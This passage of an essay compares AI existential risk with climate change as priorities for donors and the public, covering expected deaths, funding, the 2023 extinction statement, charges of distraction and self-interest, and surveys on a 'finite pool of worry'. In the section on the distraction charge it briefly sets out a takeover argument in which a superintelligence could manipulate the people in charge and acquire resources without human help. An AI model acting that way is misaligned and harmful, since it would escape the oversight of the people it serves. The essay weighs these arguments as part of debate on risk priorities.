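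Much of this advantage comes from influencing how other people spend. Giving Green, which recommends climate charities, looks for groups that change policy, develop technology or shape markets. The effect can be large. Germany's solar subsidies helped to cut the cost of solar modules by 92% between 2000 and 2020.

Defenders of AI safety can reply that their donors choose carefully too, so the fair comparison is between the best projects in each field. Someone who compares AI safety only with climate philanthropy has already excluded most of the money that climate charities try to influence, so also multiplying the value of a climate dollar by 100 would count the same advantage twice.

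Some climate work is neglected. The donor adviser Founders Pledge points out in *$178M Over Six Years* that most climate philanthropy still focuses on the United States and Europe, although most future emissions growth will be in emerging Asia. The Climate Policy Initiative finds that agriculture, industry and waste receive a small, unstable share of climate finance.

For someone concerned with existential risk, the most relevant gap is probably research on how climate change interacts with other catastrophic risks, which 80,000 Hours also considers neglected. A person with the right skills could reasonably choose this research over an ordinary job in AI safety, because the ranking compares whole fields and is little help in comparing two particular jobs within them.

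### Solvability

Solvability is the strongest part of the case for climate work. 80,000 Hours accepts that climate change is probably easier to make progress on than at least some of the problems it ranks highest. Anyone can check whether emissions are falling, and several policies have already worked. In the United Kingdom, emissions per person have fallen by a third since 2007. AI safety has no comparable measure, so a funder may spend a great deal without knowing whether the risk has gone down.

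80,000 Hours does not think climate work's advantage in solvability outweighs the differences in scale and neglectedness, but that depends on the estimates used for those two terms. The last row of the table is the least favourable to AI. Even there, with Ord's risk ratio, climate work would have to be 600 to 1,000 times as solvable as AI work to be the higher priority. With the ratio of 38 between the tournament superforecasters' AI estimate and 80,000 Hours' climate estimate, it would have to be about 240 to 380 times as solvable. But with Good Judgment's combined 1% for climate change, it would only have to be about four times as solvable.

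Falling emissions are also an imperfect measure of how much existential risk has fallen. Lower emissions should make most of the unidentified mechanisms behind Ord's estimate of climate risk less likely, but nobody can measure by how much.

### Whether effective altruism neglects climate change

Some effective altruists have argued since at least 2019 that their movement gives climate change too little attention. One complaint is that the three factors leave out urgency. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for thousands of years, so a delay of a decade does damage that later spending cannot easily undo. They also argue that because climate action is popular and attracts large sums, a small improvement in how the world spends that money could do a lot of good. And people who care about climate change may lose interest in a movement that seems to dismiss it.

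The point about urgency is a fair criticism of the formula, but it does not clearly favour climate change. Coefficient Giving is increasing its AI grants quickly because it thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years. The popularity argument is a good reason to fund groups that influence climate policy. The worry about putting people off is about recruitment, and a movement could address it by explaining its views better, without changing what it funds.

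A more basic disagreement is about what to count. Someone could accept all of Ord's probabilities and still reject the ranking because they care more about the deaths, poverty and loss of species that warming could cause this century than about the distant future.

### Counting only people alive today

One way to test this objection is to count only expected deaths among people alive today. There are about eight billion, so a 1 in 10 chance of extinction means about 800 million expected deaths. Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for AI includes outcomes other than extinction, so 800 million is an upper limit for his estimate. The tournament superforecasters put extinction alone at 0.38%, which means about 30 million expected deaths.

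For climate change, 80,000 Hours cites a 2021 study by R. Daniel Bressler in *Nature Communications*. The study estimated 83 million excess deaths by 2100 if the world warms by 4.1°C, and 9 million if warming stays at 2.4°C.

| Estimate | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| AI, Ord's 1 in 10 if all of it were extinction | 800 million |
| AI, tournament experts' 3% | 240 million |
| AI, tournament superforecasters' 0.38% | 30 million |
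| Climate change, Bressler at 4.1°C | 83 million |
| Climate change, Bressler at 2.4°C | 9 million |

AI causes more expected deaths than Bressler's hotter scenario if its extinction risk is above about 1%, and fewer than the milder one if the risk is below about 0.1%. Current policies are projected to lead to around 2.7°C of warming, which is much closer to the milder scenario. Linear interpolation between Bressler's two estimates gives 22 million deaths at that temperature, not far from the 30 million implied by the superforecasters' figure for AI.

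Both estimates are rough. Bressler counted only deaths related to heat, leaving out floods, crop failures and civil unrest, so the true toll could be much higher. But the climate estimate includes many people who have not been born yet, so it is too high as a count of deaths among people alive today. The AI figures have a similar problem, because an extinction in the 2090s would kill far fewer of today's eight billion people than an earlier one would.

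Even if the two death tolls were equal, the formula would still favour AI, because AI safety receives less money. In the last row of the table, that advantage is only a factor of 6 to 10, and a moderate difference in solvability could cancel it. A donor who cares only about people alive today and trusts the superforecasters therefore faces a close choice between AI and climate change. Such a donor should also consider global health, since malaria alone killed more than 600,000 people in 2020.

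## Public attention and the charge of self-interest

Most people encounter the comparison between AI and climate change in an interview or a headline, without probabilities or funding totals. The best-known example is from Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible. In May 2023, shortly after leaving Google to speak freely about the dangers, Hinton said that AI "might end up being more urgent" than climate change. Reuters' *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* (2023) also quotes him calling climate change "a huge risk too" and saying he would not want to tell people to stop worrying about it.

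The reason Hinton gave was that people know what to do about climate change, which is to stop burning carbon, but nobody knows what to do about AI. That has little to do with probability. Effective altruists usually count a known remedy as a reason to work on a problem, so the same observation could support spending the next dollar on climate change. It better supports starting AI research early, because nobody knows how long finding a remedy will take.

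Later that month the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* with hundreds of signatories, including Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement calls for the world to prioritize reducing the risk of extinction from AI, and gives pandemics and nuclear war as examples of other risks on that scale.

Ord's estimates do not explain why climate change is missing from that list, since he gives it and nuclear war the same 1 in 1,000. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* gives a hint. There the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, uses pandemics as an example of a danger the public overlooked until it arrived, and nuclear war as an example of successful international cooperation. Readers who discussed the omission in the forum thread *Statement on AI Extinction* guessed at political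 reasons. One thought many people would refuse to put AI on a par with climate change. Another expected attacks from both sides in the United States, because the left would see too little concern for the climate and the right would dismiss AI risk as fake too. A third regretted the omission, saying that climate change is the only major risk the world is handling well and that giving AI the same attention as pandemics would not be very reassuring.

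Other public figures have treated the response to climate change as a model for AI, not climate change as a rival for public attention. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in 2023 that the world needed a body for AI similar to the IPCC (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*).

Campaigners still use the 2023 wording. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that 93% of the 89 people who answered both surveys agreed with the statement before the talk and 96% after it. People who choose to attend such a talk are hardly typical, but 70% also agreed in a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters.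 Agreeing is easy, however, because people can do so without saying which other problem should get less.

### What AI experts believe

A stronger version of the comparison relies on expert opinion. In a 2018 explainer for Vox, the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote that most AI experts think AI poses a much larger risk of human extinction than climate change does. Readers questioned this, and the paper she links to appears only to summarise various risks. Piper also supports the claim with the views of existential risk analysts on climate change, but those analysts are a different group from AI experts.

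Later surveys support the half of the claim about AI. According to Kestin and Soares, AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave a median probability of 5%, and a mean of 16.2%, that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median is fifty times Ord's climate figure, but that ratio compares the researchers' view of AI with a philosopher's view of climate change. Piper may well be right about extinction, but many of the same researchers could still regard climate change as the greater threat overall, because they expect it to do more damage short of extinction.

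### The charge of distraction

Some people responded to the 2023 statement by using the comparison to argue against it. The blog post *Existential alarms about AI and longtermism* quotes Cheryl Rofer, a retired nuclear scientist, who wrote, "We have real, existing risks: global warming and nuclear weapons."

*The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, published in the magazine Noema in 2023, argues this complaint most fully. It says that governments can pass only so many laws a year, that academics can study only so many risks, and that people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. Richards and colleagues expect that making extinction from AI a global priority would draw effort away from the harm AI does now, for example through surveillance and disinformation. They expect the same for problems outside AI, and name climate change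 first.

Richards and colleagues compare AI with a meteor strike. A large meteor could end humanity, but a strike is so unlikely that governments spend little on deflecting one and concentrate on problems such as the transition to clean energy. Richards and colleagues think extinction by AI is also very unlikely, because AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs. A superintelligent system would therefore have reason to keep people alive until machines could run the whole economy. They argue that full automation would take a long time and that people could step in at each stage.

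The meteor comparison works only if the two probabilities are similarly low. Ord puts the risk per century at about 1 in 1,000,000 for asteroids and comets and about 1 in 10 for AI. Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that people could intervene once a superintelligence existed, since it would probably get resources without human help and could manipulate the people in charge. Much of the complaint about distraction is therefore a disagreement about how likely the catastrophe is. Someone who accepted Ord's estimate for AI would want AI to take some attention from other problems.

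Richards and colleagues support some research on existential risk, including work on giving AI systems a sense of ethics and on detecting manipulation, which they expect to be useful soon. They object only to ranking extinction by AI alongside climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

### Which losses count

Émile Torres objects to the values behind the comparison. Torres is a philosopher who once defended longtermism, the view that our effects on the very long-term future matter greatly, and now opposes it. In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021), Torres gives the example of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute, who told CNBC in late 2020 that climate change "is not going to be an existential risk unless there's a runaway scenario".

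Tallinn's claim about probability is a little stronger than Ord's view. Ord allows for some risk from mechanisms nobody has identified, and more from wars and political breakdown that warming might help cause. Torres is more concerned with what follows if Tallinn is right. *Existential alarms about AI and longtermism* reproduces a passage in which Torres imagines a climate catastrophe that cuts the human population by 75% for two thousand years. Torres writes that to someone who judges events by humanity's potential over trillions of years, this would matter about as much as a toe stubbed at age two matters to a 90-year-old man. Torres fears that people who think this way will be relaxed about a disaster that kills millions, most of them in poor countries.

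Torres is right that the definition of existential catastrophe excludes such a disaster if humanity eventually recovers. But people can accept that definition and still care about the disasters it excludes. Torres supports the charge with a line from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote that priorities "one, two, three and four" should be to reduce existential risk. Bostrom's sentence begins "For standard utilitarians", because he was working out what one moral theory implies, but Torres leaves those words out.

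Rejecting longtermism also changes the ranking less than Torres suggests, because AI can still rank level with or above climate change when only people alive today count. But it does remove the argument that climate change hardly matters because humanity would recover from it.

### Who gains from the warning

Many critics of the 2023 statement looked first at who had signed it. *Existential alarms about AI and longtermism* collects several of their complaints. Natasha Lomas of TechCrunch observed that company heads were happy to talk together about extinction but much more reluctant to discuss the harm their products were already causing. Brian Merchant of the Los Angeles Times had argued that OpenAI profits from fear, because companies that expect an upheaval will pay to be on the right side of it. The writer Robert Bateman pointed out that only weeks earlier Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,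 had talked about leaving the European market over proposed rules on disclosing training data.

A June 2023 Telegraph column, quoted by a commenter in *Statement on AI Extinction*, makes the economic version of the charge. Large companies can afford to comply with heavy regulation and new entrants often cannot, so an established company may gain from rules its own warnings help bring about. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage.

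AI companies also use a lot of electricity, so a company that ranks AI above climate change could seem to be excusing its own emissions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a related argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas for governing AI make its documented harms, including environmental ones, less visible. Richards and colleagues oppose talk of extinction but did not press this point. In 2023 they called AI's emissions "minuscule" compared with those of computing as a whole, though they took concerns about them seriously. AI's electricity use has grown a lot since then. In any case, a low chance that warming will end humanity does not excuse emissions, because most of the damage from warming falls far short of extinction.

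Defenders reply that many of those who warn about AI have no company to protect. Hinton gave up his job before speaking out. Most signatories of the 2023 statement are academics, according to a commenter in *Statement on AI Extinction*. The signatories also include Bill McKibben, one of the best-known climate campaigners in the United States, and Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University. Signing did not require them to rank AI above climate change, but it does show that people who have spent their careers on the climate can see AI as an extinction risk without regarding it as a rival cause. Another commenter relayed the criticism that a professor who signs a statement about extinction can seem responsible without having to change anything about their own work.

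Swoboda and colleagues add that executives in the tobacco and energy industries usually played down the dangers of their products. They argue that frightening politicians is a risky way to avoid regulation, and that ChatGPT's success explains the surge of investment in AI better than talk of extinction does. These points are reasonable, but they are stronger against the idea that companies want no regulation than against the idea that they want rules their smaller competitors can't afford. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

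There are commercial interests on both sides of the debate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the Noema essay, is a vice president at Google. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, also argued against concentrating on speculative future risks, and Meta's executives did not sign the 2023 statement. A reader who dismisses Altman's warning because of his job would have to dismiss these reassurances too.

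The charge also fits very different kinds of behaviour. In 2023 Lomas criticised the signatories for not calling for a pause in development. When company heads called for slower development in 2026, critics accused them of seeking regulatory capture. Both criticisms could be correct, since a company can profit from either a slowdown or a race, but an accusation that applies whatever a company does is little help in judging whether its warning is true. Readers who distrust company heads can use other estimates, such as the tournament superforecasters' estimate for AI, which is still well above 80,000 Hours' figure for climate change. Suspicion is more useful when applied to the details of the rules that companies propose, where self-interest would do the most damage.

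### Does worry about AI displace worry about the climate?

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so a new fear leaves less room for old ones. Agar and Vilaça (2025) apply this idea to AI in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*. They argue that films such as *Terminator 2* have made hostile AI a "charismatic" threat, in the way that tigers are charismatic animals and blind mole-rats are not. As a result, people may worry about AI for reasons unrelated to evidence, and worry too little about climate change, which has no villain. But they do not estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is, so they cannot show that people worry about it too much. They also assume that worry is limited in the way Weber proposed, an assumption researchers have tested with other threats.

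COVID-19 was a severe test of whether a new worry displaces concern about climate change. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during lockdown. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was just as serious as before. On the fourth, its seriousness for themselves and their families, the average fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. Yet the share of British tweets in the sample containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% to 0.064%.

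*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found the same split in the United States, Italy and China. As COVID-19 took up more attention, people paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. The paper concludes that there is limited evidence for a finite pool of worry, and this is more persuasive because Weber co-wrote the paper.

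War may even increase concern about climate change. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, analysed telephone interviews with 2,014 Ukrainians from autumn 2023. People who said the war had completely changed their lives had 2.4 times the odds of being highly worried about climate-related weather, compared with those it had affected least. Błaszczyk and Dyczek had no survey from before the war, so the result may only reflect anxious people giving higher answers to both questions. They also cite contrary evidence that concern about climate change fell during the recession that began in 2008, and that mentioning COVID-19 or Russian aggression reduced support for climate policy in one European experiment.

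The best evidence on AI itself comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant in the main treatment groups read five news headlines with short introductions, all on one topic: AI as a catastrophic risk, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. Participants then rated, among other things, how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was and how much it would matter.

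The headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The one worrying result was in the second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

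These experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. But those are also harms from AI, and a story about one danger of AI might remind people of others, while it would not remind them of climate change. Participants could rate every harm as serious, whereas a newspaper has limited space on its front page. Hoes and Gilardi asked how important other societal issues were, but the main text of their article doesn't report the results.

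No published study seems to have tested whether fear of AI reduces concern about climate change. Judging by the pandemic, a large fall in worry is unlikely, because COVID-19 disrupted daily life far more than any warning about AI has. A fall in attention is more plausible, but it would require warnings about extinction to hold the public's interest. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that such warnings have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead.

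Surveys of the public also cannot show what happens inside governments and foundations, where a few people decide what to fund. Swoboda and colleagues point out that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risk and signed several on deepfakes and other current problems, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that extinction had come to dominate the agenda. For climate change, the closest evidence is the record of large donors. The best-known donors to cut their climate giving do not appear to have moved to AI safety, and Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan were drawn by the hope of using AI in medicine. Enthusiasm for AI may therefore draw more money away from climate work than fear of AI does.
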